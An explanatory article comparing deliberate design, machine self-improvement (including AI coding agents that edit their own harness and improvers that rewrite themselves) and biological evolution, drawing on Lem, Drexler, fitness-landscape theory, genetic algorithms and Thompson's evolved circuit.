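# Can technical systems design and improve themselves, and how does this compare with biological evolution?

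## What it means for a machine to design or improve itself

Machine self-improvement is the idea that technical systems could take over the design of technical systems, including their own successors. Engineers have used machines to make machines for centuries, and computers have helped lay out the chips of later computers for decades, but people decided what the new machine should be. It is an open question whether machines can make that decision too. Biological evolution is the standard of comparison because it produced eyes, wings and brains without a designer. For most of its history, the idea of machine self-improvement stayed abstract. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), AI systems have since become good enough at programming, mathematics and research to make it plausible that one could build a better one, which would then build a better one still.

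### Natural selection and design

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the theory of natural selection in 1858. The biologist Richard Lewontin later reduced it to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out: individuals in a population differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents in those differences, and the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Darwin used wolves as an example. Wolves with longer legs run faster and catch more prey. Because they are better fed, they leave more pups, which also have long legs.

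The effect compounds over generations. If long-legged wolves leave 10% more offspring than the others, and pups inherit their parents' leg length exactly, the ratio of long-legged to short-legged wolves grows by 10% every generation. At that rate, long-legged wolves go from 1% of the population to 99% in fewer than 100 generations. Many such changes in succession can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

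Genetic variation arises without regard to what the organism needs. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed this in 1943 by growing many separate cultures of bacteria and exposing each to a virus that kills them. Most cultures had few or no survivors and a handful had a great many, as expected if resistant mutants had appeared by chance, some early and some late, before the virus was added. If the virus had caused the resistance, every culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, argues that selection can also work on variation that already leans in a useful direction, though selection then explains less of the result. The contrast between evolution and design, however, depends on variation that arises without regard to need.

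Deliberate design means choosing a structure before it is built, using a model of what it will do. It has the same basic outline as natural selection. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1996) reduced evolution to "a generator and a test", in which one process produces new forms and another weeds them out. An engineer also produces alternatives and discards most of them. The two processes differ in where the alternatives come from and how they are tested. In evolution, mutation and the reshuffling of genes supply the alternatives, and survival and reproduction test them, so every intermediate form must be able to survive and reproduce. In design, the alternatives come from knowledge, and the test is an evaluator, meaning a proof, a trial or a measurement that determines which changes are kept. Much of the testing can happen on paper, so an engineer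 can reject a faulty bridge design without building the bridge.

A range of mixed methods lies between these extremes, and Castle, Stock and Gorochowski (2024), in *Engineering is evolution*, arrange them by how many variants each method must try. Their example is a promoter, a stretch of DNA that sets how often a cell reads a gene. A promoter 100 letters long has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible sequences. Random sampling could not find the best one, but it can find a poor one, because about a tenth of random sequences of that length show some promoter activity. In directed evolution, a biologist mutates an imperfect promoter, measures the variants and breeds from the best. Populations of hundreds or thousands are then enough for a satisfactory result. An engineer with a good mathematical model may need only a few attempts, and someone with complete knowledge would need one.

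Castle and colleagues conclude that all design is a kind of evolution. Their scale could equally show that knowledge substitutes for trials. This is probably the more useful reading, since people who favour design and people who favour evolution disagree mostly about how much knowledge is available in a given field and how hard it is to get. On this reading, evolution also accumulates some knowledge, because a living lineage carries forward what worked for its ancestors and its next trial starts from there.

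### Peaks and valleys

Biologists picture the search as a walk over a fitness landscape. Each point is a possible genetic make-up, neighbouring points differ by one mutation, and height represents fitness, roughly the number of offspring an organism with that make-up can expect to leave. Natural selection moves a population uphill, which leads to the summit if there is only one, but if there are several, the population may stop on a minor one. Simon compared this to a walker in California who only ever climbs, and who may end up on Nob Hill in San Francisco and never see Mount Whitney, the state's highest peak.

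*Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations* (Kvitek and Sherlock, 2011) describes a small, real example in a yeast population that had lived on scarce sugar for 448 generations. Two kinds of mutation had spread, each more than once. One disabled a gene called *MTH1*, and the other multiplied the genes *HXT6* and *HXT7*, which make proteins that carry sugar into the cell. Either mutation alone made the yeast grow faster than its ancestor, but the researchers never found both in the same cell. When they built a strain with both, it did worse than even the ancestor. The two mutations therefore lead to separate fitness peaks, with lower fitness between them. A population made up entirely of *MTH1* mutants could not reach the other peak through steps that each increased fitness, even if that peak were higher. In the experiment, *HXT* cells did displace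 *MTH1* mutants in one part of the population, apparently because some cells without the *MTH1* mutation remained and could gain the *HXT* mutation instead.

The opposite case, in which two mutations can each do harm alone but help together, matters more for the comparison with design. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes this pattern as a fitness valley. For example, the original organism might have a fitness of 1.0, each single mutant 0.9 and the double mutant 1.2. Selection tends to remove each mutation before the other can occur in the same organism, unless the population is large enough, or mutation frequent enough, for both to appear together. The double mutant is a coordinated change, meaning an improvement that works only if several parts change at once. A designer with a good model of the organism can make such a change directly.

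How often such valleys stop evolution has to be measured. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape*, a study of a bacterial gene switch, reports many peaks but also routes that evolution can follow. Foresight has limits too, as Simon pointed out. A society starting afresh would choose metric units over English ones, but a society that already uses English units can see that metric is better and still find that switching is never worthwhile.

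### Four abilities

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish four things a system might do: copy itself, build something different, improve itself, and improve how it improves. A system can do one of these without the others.

A bacterium copies itself by dividing. A computer worm copies itself by sending its code to other computers, which run it and send it on. Anything that brings about copies of itself, whether a gene, an organism or a machine, is a replicator. Copying alone does not improve a replicator. Selection can act on inexact copies; Godfrey-Smith observes that offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. The worm depends on computers that people built, while the bacterium makes its own parts from simple chemicals. No engineer has yet built a physical machine that makes a complete copy of itself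 from raw materials, though the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how one could be organised.

Building something different from oneself is more common, as when a spider spins a web or a factory robot welds a car. The most important machine here is the coding agent, which consists of a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text that can write prose and code) and software that lets the model read files, write code and run it. Given a task, the agent edits the files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Engineers call the surrounding software the harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes in the harness everything that turns a model into an agent, such as instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules.

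In molecular manufacturing, a proposal associated above all with the engineer Eric Drexler, machines would make products by placing molecules at chosen positions, much as a factory robot places car parts. Cells also build with molecules, but many of their parts self-assemble, bumping around in water until they stick together. No molecular factory of this kind exists, but advocates have expected that one could also build copies of itself.

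*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as self-improvement only if it alters the system itself, not just its output, and the system keeps the change and uses it in later tasks. Its stricter standard also requires a test showing that the change does not lower performance. A coding agent can edit its own harness, because the harness is a program. SICA (self-improving coding agent) rewrites its code, scores the new version on a set of tasks, and keeps the scored versions as starting points for more editing. The closest parallel in a living body may be the immune system. During an infection, the cells that make antibodies multiply and mutate, and those whose antibodies bind the invader more tightly multiply more, so the animal ends up better defended than it was before.

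Natural selection can give a lineage of wolves longer legs over generations, but no individual wolf grows longer legs through it. Comparisons between machines and evolution can easily confuse the individual with the lineage. Programs like SICA add to this confusion because each version is both an edited form of the same program and a descendant of the previous version.

A system can also improve the way it improves. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes this from plain self-improvement with two questions: "Does the system act better?" and "Does the new procedure teach better?" The biological counterpart is evolvability, which is how readily a system produces working, sometimes better, variants when it changes in small random steps. Castle and colleagues give body plans, symmetries and functional modules as examples. A mutation that lengthens both of an animal's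 legs is more likely to be useful than one that lengthens only the left, so an animal whose development links the two legs will benefit more from its mutations. In this way, past evolution has changed the variation available to later evolution.

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, was an early attempt at a machine that could improve itself. It stored its own rules of thumb in a form it could rewrite. But Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that its success relied heavily on its user, who evaluated the output and threw out the rules that led nowhere.

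*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its improver, the part that proposes changes and decides which to keep. In a controlled test, the experimenters took a system that had already gone through one round of improvement and continued from it twice under equal budgets, once with the original improver and once with the rewritten one. The original added 4.9 points to the average score and the rewritten one added 7.2. This directly demonstrates, on one system, that the way of improving had itself improved. It doesn't demonstrate runaway growth, because by the fifth round the gains had shrunk to 0.7 points with the original improver and 1.4 with the rewritten one. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that the budgets also left out the resources used to rewrite the improver. They report a similar test of another system, AIDE², in which the old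 and new improvers scored about the same after three runs each, at about 0.780 and 0.782.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement that also makes the system better at making further improvements. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design more intelligent ones. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave the term roughly its present meaning, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with the key distinction between expanding a system's capacity to improve and merely raising its performance on tasks. Dong and colleagues base a standard of proof on that distinction, requiring the changed process to produce a better next improvement than an unchanged copy of the old process would have.

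The term "self-improvement" is often used more loosely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) points out that some software researchers apply it to loops that refine a prompt, a memory store or a set of tools while the underlying language model stays fixed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it for AI that helps with AI research and so leads to systems that can help more. People may still take part in that process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that no single program needs to rewrite itself, because agents, human researchers, automatic tests and data centres can carry out the improvement together.

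*When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a strict definition that requires an AI system to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. In June 2026, the company wrote of that goal, "We are not there yet."

These definitions measure two separate things, how much of the work people still do and whether the improver gets better. A laboratory of human researchers with ever better AI tools could speed up from year to year without meeting Anthropic's definition. A fully automatic system could meet it even if each successor was a smaller advance than the one before. Predictions of an explosive rise in machine intelligence depend on the improver getting better by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of each further step.

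### Where the positions part

There are four positions on these ideas. The first is that deliberate design can outdo natural selection, because a designer with a model can make coordinated changes that small blind steps rarely reach. The second is that evolution is better at designing complicated things, and that engineers should use it inside their machines. The third is that self-improvement will compound, with each improved designer producing a better one. The fourth is to reject the whole programme, especially molecular manufacturing, because it rests on conceptual mistakes about what machines, organisms and design are.

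Researchers disagree on five questions. Can a machine build something more complicated than itself, or must each generation be simpler than the one before? Can a system tell whether a change to itself is an improvement, or does it need a person to judge, as EURISKO relied on its user? When engineers apply both design and evolution to the same task, which works better, and for what kinds of task? Do the rules that engineers use for gears and bearings still hold at the scale of molecules, where heat keeps every part in motion? And how much have AI systems measurably improved AI systems so far?

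## The case that deliberate design can outdo natural selection

In "A Lampoon of Evolution", the last chapter of *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish novelist and essayist Stanisław Lem judged evolution as one might judge an engineer and made eight criticisms of it. He knew that evolution has no aims and used the language of design figuratively. He also granted that the process began with little more than a hot ocean, lightning and a great deal of time, and that it probably made the best possible use of its materials. His criticisms concern only the results, judged by an engineer's standards.

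Several of the criticisms of natural selection come down to a difference between its goals and a designer's. The tusks of an old mammoth grew until they crossed, and the animal slowly starved. Selection could not remove this defect because it appeared only after the mammoth had stopped breeding. Lem makes a similar point about ageing and birth defects. He says that where only the number of surviving offspring counts, failures persist that no car maker would accept. The tusks were bad for the mammoth, but they don't show that design is the more capable process, because an engineer who cared only about the number of calves would have left them alone too.

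Lem's fourth charge is that evolution cannot reach a solution by gradual changes unless each change is useful in the generation in which it appears. His main example is the heart, a muscle that receives its own blood through vessels in its walls. Each contraction squeezes those vessels, so the supply of oxygen falls just when the muscle is working hardest. Lem imagined an electromagnetic pump instead, with an electric organ in place of the muscle and blood cells that respond to its changing field. Some fish already have electric organs, and cells can make molecules with a positive and a negative end. But the heart and the tissue that makes blood would have to change at the same time, because neither change is useful without the other. Lem gave no calculation to show that such a heart would pump better, so the example illustrates a kind of change that gradual evolution cannot make, but does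 not show that this particular change would be an improvement.

Lem's other example, the wheel, has held up less well. A wheel needs an axle, a hub and a disc to work, so Lem thought that no series of useful steps could lead to one. In the 1970s biologists established that many bacteria swim by rotating a stiff filament attached to a motor with a shaft and bearings. Some parts of that motor closely resemble parts of a molecular syringe that bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells. An incomplete machine may be useful for something other than its final purpose. Anyone who argues that a machine could not have evolved because half of it would be useless has to rule out every other use, which is difficult.

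The sixth charge against evolution is that a solution stays in the lineage where it arose. Sharks and rodents have each evolved a solution to worn teeth, but humans have neither, and many lose their teeth in old age. An engineer can copy a good idea from a rival firm or an animal. The charge applies better to animals than to bacteria, which do pass genes from one species to another.

Lem concluded that "man can beat Nature". The argument is that some self-maintaining systems that physics allows can form without a designer, through a series of stages each of which is likely enough to follow from the last, while others would work perfectly well once built but have no such route leading to them. Nature can produce only the first group, and a designer with enough knowledge could produce both. The logic is hard to dispute, but getting enough knowledge is difficult, and Lem compared engineers who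 hope to rival the cell to ants who plan to move the Himalayas. A large computer of the early 1960s needed thirty hours to find the best balance of reaction speeds in a model cell, a problem that a bacterium solves in a fraction of a second. In the same book, Lem also proposed that scientists should grow knowledge by a kind of selection, so despite his lampoon, he did not expect design to manage without evolution.

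### Design as cheaper trial and error

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made molecular manufacturing widely known, puts design and evolution closer together than Lem did. Its second chapter treats design as a form of evolution, much as Simon did. On this view, a designer still works by trial and error, but the trials take fewer resources and each failure can inform the next attempt.

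In the fifth chapter, Drexler argues that machines could take over this work. He separates technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with people, and holds that automated engineering needs only the technical kind. Language models, however, could hold a conversation before they could do much engineering. One of his examples is Lenat's program EURISKO, which in 1981 won a national tournament for designing fleets of imaginary warships and won again the next year under changed rules. Drexler also expected that an artificial brain with molecule-sized parts could think about a million times faster than a human one, completing a year of thought in about half a minute. This estimate depends on parts that nobody has yet made, and it covers only the thinking. A month-long laboratory test would still take a month unless experiments became faster too.

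Drexler still thought highly of evolution. In *Comparative Ecology*, he and Miller call it a "particularly powerful" source of order and count human bodies and languages among its most impressive products. They wanted to use it in computing. Drexler's claim for design is narrower than Lem's and rests on one thing that evolution has trouble doing.

### Changes that have to happen together

Drexler made that claim in a 1989 paper, *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems: Contrasts in Evolutionary Capacity*, and later summarized it in three steps. The Futurismic blog post *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reprints the summary.

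The first step in the argument is that anything that evolves must fairly often be able to change significantly in one place, with no matching change elsewhere, and still work. It must also sometimes benefit from such a change. Still working is a strict requirement, because the altered organism has to compete with its unaltered relatives.

The second step is that organisms meet this condition, and that doing so has shaped how they develop and how their parts fit together. Lem's description of the cell illustrates this. Heat makes raw materials drift through the cell's fluid, and each enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction) picks out the molecules it can use. A cell that starts to make a new enzyme therefore needs no new pipe to supply it. Larger bodies have a similar looseness. When a bone grows longer, the skin and blood vessels around it grow to match.

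The third step is that machines do not have to meet the condition, and generally don't. A wider piston will not fit the old cylinder, and a wider cylinder may need a new engine block, but engineers can change all three in the same drawing. They can also keep developing a design before it works, whereas organisms have to survive and reproduce in every generation. Frank Whittle patented a jet engine in 1930 and first ran one in 1937, and the design was worth working on in the years between, even though it powered nothing.

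Design should therefore be able to reach some structures that selection cannot, or can reach only with extraordinary luck, because their parts depend on each other so tightly that every halfway version fails.

A reader commenting on the Futurismic post objects that the comparison is unfair, because people count an organism as working if it survives and breeds but expect a machine to do its job perfectly. Another reader points out that some programs keep running, more or less, after someone deletes random pieces of their code. Both comments somewhat weaken the popular version of the argument, in which brains survive damage and computer chips do not. They weaken Drexler's version less, because an organism that survives but leaves fewer offspring than its relatives also fails his test.

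### How long blind search takes

When an improvement needs several mutations at once, the wait for it grows exponentially with the number of mutations. Suppose that it needs k particular mutations, each with a chance u of occurring in any one birth, and that an organism with only some of them leaves no offspring. All k must then occur in the same birth, which has a probability of u<sup>k</sup>. If there are N births in each generation, the wait for the first success is about 1/(N·u<sup>k</sup>) generations.

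*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an error rate of 10<sup>-8</sup> per letter of DNA per generation, which is a reasonable value for u. The table uses an N of one billion. Its last column shows the opposite extreme, in which the intermediate forms do no harm.

| Mutations needed | Wait if all intermediates die (generations) | Wait if all intermediates are harmless (generations) |
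|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10 million | about 3,000 |
| 3 | 10<sup>15</sup> | about 100,000 |

For bacteria that divide every twenty minutes, ten million generations is about 380 years. The wait for three mutations is 38 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe, and each further mutation multiplies it by a hundred million. These are waits for the first appearance only, and most new mutations disappear by chance even when they help. By Yudkowsky's rule of thumb, a mutation that gives a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading through the population, so the wait for a lasting change in the middle column is about seventeen times longer.

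The waits in the last column are so much shorter because a harmless mutation can persist, so the second mutation can occur in a descendant thousands of generations later rather than in the same birth as the first. After t generations, every organism has a line of t ancestors, and a given mutation could have arisen in any of them, so the organism's chance of carrying all k mutations is about (u·t)<sup>k</sup>. The wait ends when N·(u·t)<sup>k</sup> reaches about 1.

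Real cases lie between the two columns. If each of two mutations alone reduces its carrier's offspring by 10%, selection removes the carriers gradually. Each mutation arises in ten births per generation, so about a hundred carriers of each are alive at any time. Those two hundred organisms produce the double mutant in about 500,000 generations, a twentieth of the time it takes when either mutation alone is fatal.

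Biologists call this route stochastic tunnelling. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) describes how the successful double mutant arises among carriers of the first mutation while they are still a minority. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) adds that most of the population therefore never enters the valley. In very small populations, a harmful mutation can instead take over the whole population by chance, and evolution continues from there. This can happen when population size multiplied by the loss of fitness is around 1, which means about ten individuals for a 10% loss.

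The usual route also depends on the mutation rate. According to *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010), tunnelling is rare when the mutation rate is below 1/N<sup>2</sup>, and both routes occur between 1/N<sup>2</sup> and 1/N. The rate in the table is ten times 1/N, at which tunnelling is the usual route. Larger populations wait less because they produce more double mutants. Theoretical models often hold population size fixed, which makes the wait look safer than it is. *Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition* (2018) points out that a real population may die out before the first useful mutation arrives.

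An easier improvement can also prevent a larger one, which is close to what Lem meant by calling evolution shortsighted. In the models of *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories*, a mutation with an immediate benefit spreads before the second mutation of the two-step combination has occurred. As the beneficial mutation spreads, fewer organisms remain in which that combination could arise, and those organisms are less fit than the new average.

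These results weaken any claim that selection cannot make coordinated changes, since it regularly does so when the population is large and the intermediates are harmless or only slightly harmful. Drexler's argument mostly stands, because it concerns machines in which nearly all the intermediates would be fatal. Living things seem to need few simultaneous changes partly because lineages that needed many evolved little.

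The same arithmetic applies to designers. Someone who makes a hundred changes at once, with a 99% chance of getting each one right, has a 37% chance of getting them all right. If the chance for each change is 90%, the chance of getting them all right falls to about one in 38,000. The designer's advantage over evolution is that the chance of getting each change right is close to one instead of close to zero. Engineers can also test parts separately, whereas natural selection tests whole organisms. They can run a pump on a bench and correct it before installing it, so they don't have to get every part right on the first try. But when engineers have neither a good model nor a way to test parts separately, a design with many new parts may be hardly more likely to work than a random mutation.

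### An encoding that would let machines evolve

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler helped to found, published a short reply called *Organic vs machine evolution*. It accepts that rigid machines need coordinated changes but points out that mutation acts on the genome, from which the body is then built. The ability to evolve therefore depends on whether workable designs lie close together in the space of genomes. For example, replacing a machine's quarter-inch pipes with half-inch ones, along with the fittings, valves and supports, might take ten mutations if the machine's description lists every part separately. If the description is highly compressed, a single bit could set the size of all these parts, and the process that builds the machine would coordinate the changes.

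In the formula above, that reduces k, the number of simultaneous mutations needed, from ten to one. The wait falls from 10<sup>71</sup> generations to a tenth of a generation. So the reply is correct in principle, and rigidity alone does not stop a machine from evolving.

But the encoding has to link the right parts. A bit that changes the pipes and valves together is useful, but one that changes the pipes and wiring together would probably wreck the machine. Compression alone does not ensure that small changes to the code produce sensible machines. Someone has to know in advance which parts will need to change together, and the encoding will do little for changes they did not foresee. It therefore relies on the same knowledge that lets a designer make coordinated changes directly.

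The encoding could instead evolve. Conrad (1990), in *The geometry of evolution*, argues that evolvability can itself evolve, for instance because it accompanies greater reliability. Animals whose legs lengthen together are presumably an example. But evolving an encoding is slow and requires a machine that can already evolve a little.

John von Neumann had considered a related choice decades earlier. He preferred to give a self-copying machine the consecutive steps for building it, rather than a description of its parts and how they fit together (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). The steps are like a recipe, and the description is like a blueprint. A mutation early in a recipe can alter the whole product, while a late one can adjust a detail. A change to a blueprint alters only the part it describes, which may then no longer fit the others.

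### Replicators that cannot evolve

Drexler concluded from this argument that a self-copying system of molecular machines need not be capable of evolving, and that building one that could evolve "would be a distinct and challenging goal". Freitas and Merkle quote this conclusion and add that, for safety, the designers of any self-copying machines meant to make useful products should ensure that the machines cannot evolve and gradually change into something nobody chose.

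Selection needs inherited variation, so Freitas and Merkle recommend faithful copying and no sex or other exchanges of genes, which produce new combinations. They would give the machine a blueprint and only the abilities it needs, rather than make it a universal constructor like von Neumann's, which could build anything described to it. A checksum, a number computed from the whole set of instructions, could be used to detect any alteration and stop construction. The design should also be brittle, so that a small random change almost always stops the machine from working. Brittleness is a fault in ordinary engineering, but here it turns the long waits in the table into a safety margin.

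Yudkowsky describes a stricter version, which the Foresight Institute had suggested, in which the instructions are encrypted so that changing one bit scrambles the whole decrypted text. In the compressed genome of the pipe example, by contrast, changing one bit makes a coordinated and sensible change.

Errors might still be inherited without any change to the instructions. A robot arm with a missing atom might build arms that lack the same atom, just as misfolded proteins called prions cause other proteins to misfold. Freitas and Merkle treat this as an open question for any particular design. Yudkowsky thinks the effect would be tiny. If a device copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a lucky defect shortens this to 999.99999 seconds, the advantage is too small for selection to have much effect. The machines would also run out of raw material after a few generations, while evolution needs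 many generations in which much of the population dies and makes room.

That argument is convincing about complicated new abilities. It is weaker about simple failures, as a reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay points out. Suppose that each device keeps copying itself until a separate circuit switches it off. A single mutation that disables the switch would be enough for runaway growth, without a long accumulation of improvements. Encryption protects well against this if the fault is in the instructions, because a damaged copy would not work. If the fault is only in one device's switch and its offspring inherit sound instructions, that device keeps making copies but the copies stop copying themselves, so the population grows steadily rather than exponentially. The dangerous case is a device that has a broken switch and builds the same fault into its copies, and someone would have to examine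 the actual machine to rule that out.

A machine's ability to copy itself may be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two imaginary desktop factories. One makes its products from simple chemicals such as acetylene. The other only assembles ready-made blocks, so it is much easier to design it to copy itself. But a hostile government that wanted to develop the whole technology would learn far more from the first, which cannot copy itself.

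Freitas and Merkle insist on these precautions because they expect evolvable hardware to gain new capabilities faster than centrally planned hardware, and they worry that this will tempt engineers. Their reason is awkward for the case for design, since it gives evolution the advantage in speed of improvement. They prefer designed machines because people can predict and control them.

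## The case for letting evolution do the designing

Deliberate design is only as good as the designer's model, and engineers have good models of bridges and jet engines but poor ones of brains, cells and economies. The case for evolution is that variation and selection can improve something nobody understands, provided there is a way to tell which variants work better. Lem made this case earlier in the book that ends with the lampoon.

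### Lem's two evolutions

The second chapter of *Summa Technologiae* treats living things and machines as two families with similar histories. A new kind usually starts as a poor copy of an old one. The first cars looked like horse-drawn coaches and were slower than horses, and the first land animals had become bad swimmers but could not yet walk well. If the new kind succeeds, it branches out, as the car did into buses, lorries and tanks. Lem compares chrome trim to the peacock's tail because it sells cars but does not help them run.

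Lem's comparison of the two processes' methods is more useful than these likenesses, which don't show that the processes work in the same way. He pointed out that for most of history engineers, like evolution, worked by trial and error. They had steam engines before thermodynamics, and they built bridges before they could do the calculations for them. During the Second World War, German engineers had no theory of supersonic rocket flight from which to calculate the shape of the V-2, so they found it by testing one model after another in a wind tunnel.

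Lem thought tinkering could lead an inventor to a dynamo but not to a nuclear reactor, and he suspected that people had already found most of what patience and intuition alone could find. Although this seemed to favour design, the versatility of living cells drew him back to evolution. People make specialised tools such as pliers, drills and hammers, each of which reproduces a single movement of the hand, while cells with the same basic parts make up a camomile plant, a crocodile and a human being. Lem wanted people to understand the methods behind this versatility, though not necessarily to copy the products.

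When evolution's trials fail, organisms die. In *Existential Technologies*, Konior quotes Lem's argument that people who master evolution's methods become responsible for the results, although nature never was.

### Farming information

In the seventh chapter, Lem proposed a way to automate science. He observed that conscious thought can handle very few variables. A skier on a slalom course controls hundreds of them without thinking, while a mathematician doing a proof handles far fewer. Scientific theories therefore use few variables, and scientists struggle to predict living things and societies, which depend on many at once. Yet such systems work without mathematics. Lem estimated that the chemical formulas for every step from a fertilised egg to an adult would not fit on the surface of the Earth, but the egg develops without them. A gardener who wants apples plants a tree and doesn't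 need to know how it makes them. Lem suggested that scientists could grow theories in a similar way.

To explain how selection gathers information, he described a children's game. Each child gets a packet containing a cape in some shade of grey and a set of instructions. Wearing the cape, the child runs down a dark grey corridor while a marksman shoots peas through a window. Any child who isn't hit passes the packet to a child in the next group. After several rounds most of the capes are dark grey, so they now carry information about the walls, although nobody chose the colour. The runners also learn to keep low, but they can't pass this on because they hand over only the packet. If the factory makes a spotted cape by mistake, its wearer is an easy target, unless someone has covered the walls with spots.

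Lem's information farm works on the same principle but selects for accurate prediction. He imagined several trillion large molecules growing in a fluid, each changing in steps that might match the steps of a real process, such as the motion of five bodies under gravity. An instrument he called a sieve monitors the real process and releases particles that record its current state. Growing molecules that match the record stick to it and go on to the next sieve, and the rest drop out. The molecules that pass every sieve are working models of the process. A second population then grows to imitate the first with fewer variables. Its survivors amount to a theory, because they have lost the details that don't affect the prediction.

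The cyberneticist Ross Ashby had suggested a simpler method, filtering useful ideas out of pure noise. By Ashby's figures, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the binomial theorem in binary code several hundred thousand times a second, along with vastly more nonsense. Each extra binary digit in an idea halves how often it appears, which is the waiting-time problem again. Lem preferred to start with fewer candidates that already had some structure. He compared himself to a teacher of dragon-fighting whose pupil could find no dragons, because he did not know what molecules could do the job.

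Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, concludes that Lem expected people to evolve machine intelligence rather than design it, and so anticipated deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data. Brown's best evidence is the book's closing paragraph, where Lem wrote that the language of the genes "constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only philosophies". The parallel is only partial. Nobody writes the rules a trained network follows, but the usual training method calculates which way to adjust each number in the network to reduce its errors, and mutation has no such guidance. Brown also makes Lem sound more decided than he was. Wittenberg (2013), in *Indecision and Splendid Excess*, finds that Lem never settled how technology and biology relate, and counts this as a strength of the book.

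### A genetic algorithm, step by step

A genetic algorithm is similar to Lem's farm but much more modest, and it runs on an ordinary computer. It stores candidate solutions as strings of symbols and breeds new candidates from the better ones. The user has to supply a way to write each candidate as a string, called an encoding, and a way to score the candidates.

Suppose that a hiker can carry 10 kg and wants the most valuable load from six items.

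| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Value | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The encoding uses one bit per item, with 1 for "take" and 0 for "leave". The score is the total value of the load, or zero if it weighs too much. The program starts with four random bit strings.

| String | Load | Weight (kg) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100100 | A, D | 8 | 13 |
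| 010001 | B, F | 5 | 8 |
| 000110 | D, E | 5 | 7 |
| 111000 | A, B, C | 13 | 0 |

The program starts with selection, keeping the two best strings as parents and discarding the other two. In recombination, also called crossover, it cuts both parents at the same place and swaps the ends. A cut after the second bit gives the children 100001 and 010100. Mutation then flips a few bits at random. If it flips the third bit of the first child and the fifth bit of the second, the children become 101001, which scores 16, and 010110, which scores 14. Both score higher than their parents. The two parents and two children form the next population, and the cycle repeats.

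The best possible load is A, B and F, with a score of 17. The leading string, 101001, stands for A, C and F, so reaching the best load means swapping C for B, which takes two mutations. Dropping C alone cuts the score to 10, and adding B alone makes the pack too heavy. If each bit has a one in six chance of flipping, about one child in 75 will have exactly those two bits flipped.

Crossover could produce the best load, 110001, in one step by cutting 101001 and 010001 after the first bit and joining the start of the first to the end of the second. But the program is about to discard 010001, which has the lowest score of the four. Practical genetic algorithms use larger populations and usually give weaker strings some chance to reproduce.

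### A circuit that nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a genetic algorithm that worked on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from, so there were about 10<sup>542</sup> possible strings.

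The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady five volts for one and zero for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this trivial, but Thompson provided none, and many people thought the task impossible. A signal passes through a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one wave of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

The population was 50 strings. For each string, the computer configured the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and measured the difference in average output voltage between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of parents that the program picked by rank, so that the best string had, on average, twice as many offspring as one ranked in the middle. Each offspring had an average of 2.7 mutations.

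The best of the first 50 random circuits put out five volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. Clear progress began around generation 650, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

Thompson then locked cells at fixed values, one after another, and found that only 32 mattered. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet locking one of them badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

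An engineer could not have searched for this circuit, because designing it on paper would mean solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Engineers avoid this by splitting a system into parts and limiting how the parts affect each other, for example by treating every logic gate as either on or off. The evolving circuits used the gates as groups of transistors and produced voltages between on and off. Because the computer tested the physical chip, it needed no model of these effects. The experiment shows that selection can find working designs that engineers' models do not cover. It is less clear whether the result beats a good human design. Thompson thought it used much less silicon than an engineer would need, but conceded that a genius might prove him wrong.

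Drexler's argument about rigid machines has little force here because no setting of the cells could damage the chip, and every string produced some circuit that the computer could score. Circuits that only partly worked could therefore leave offspring.

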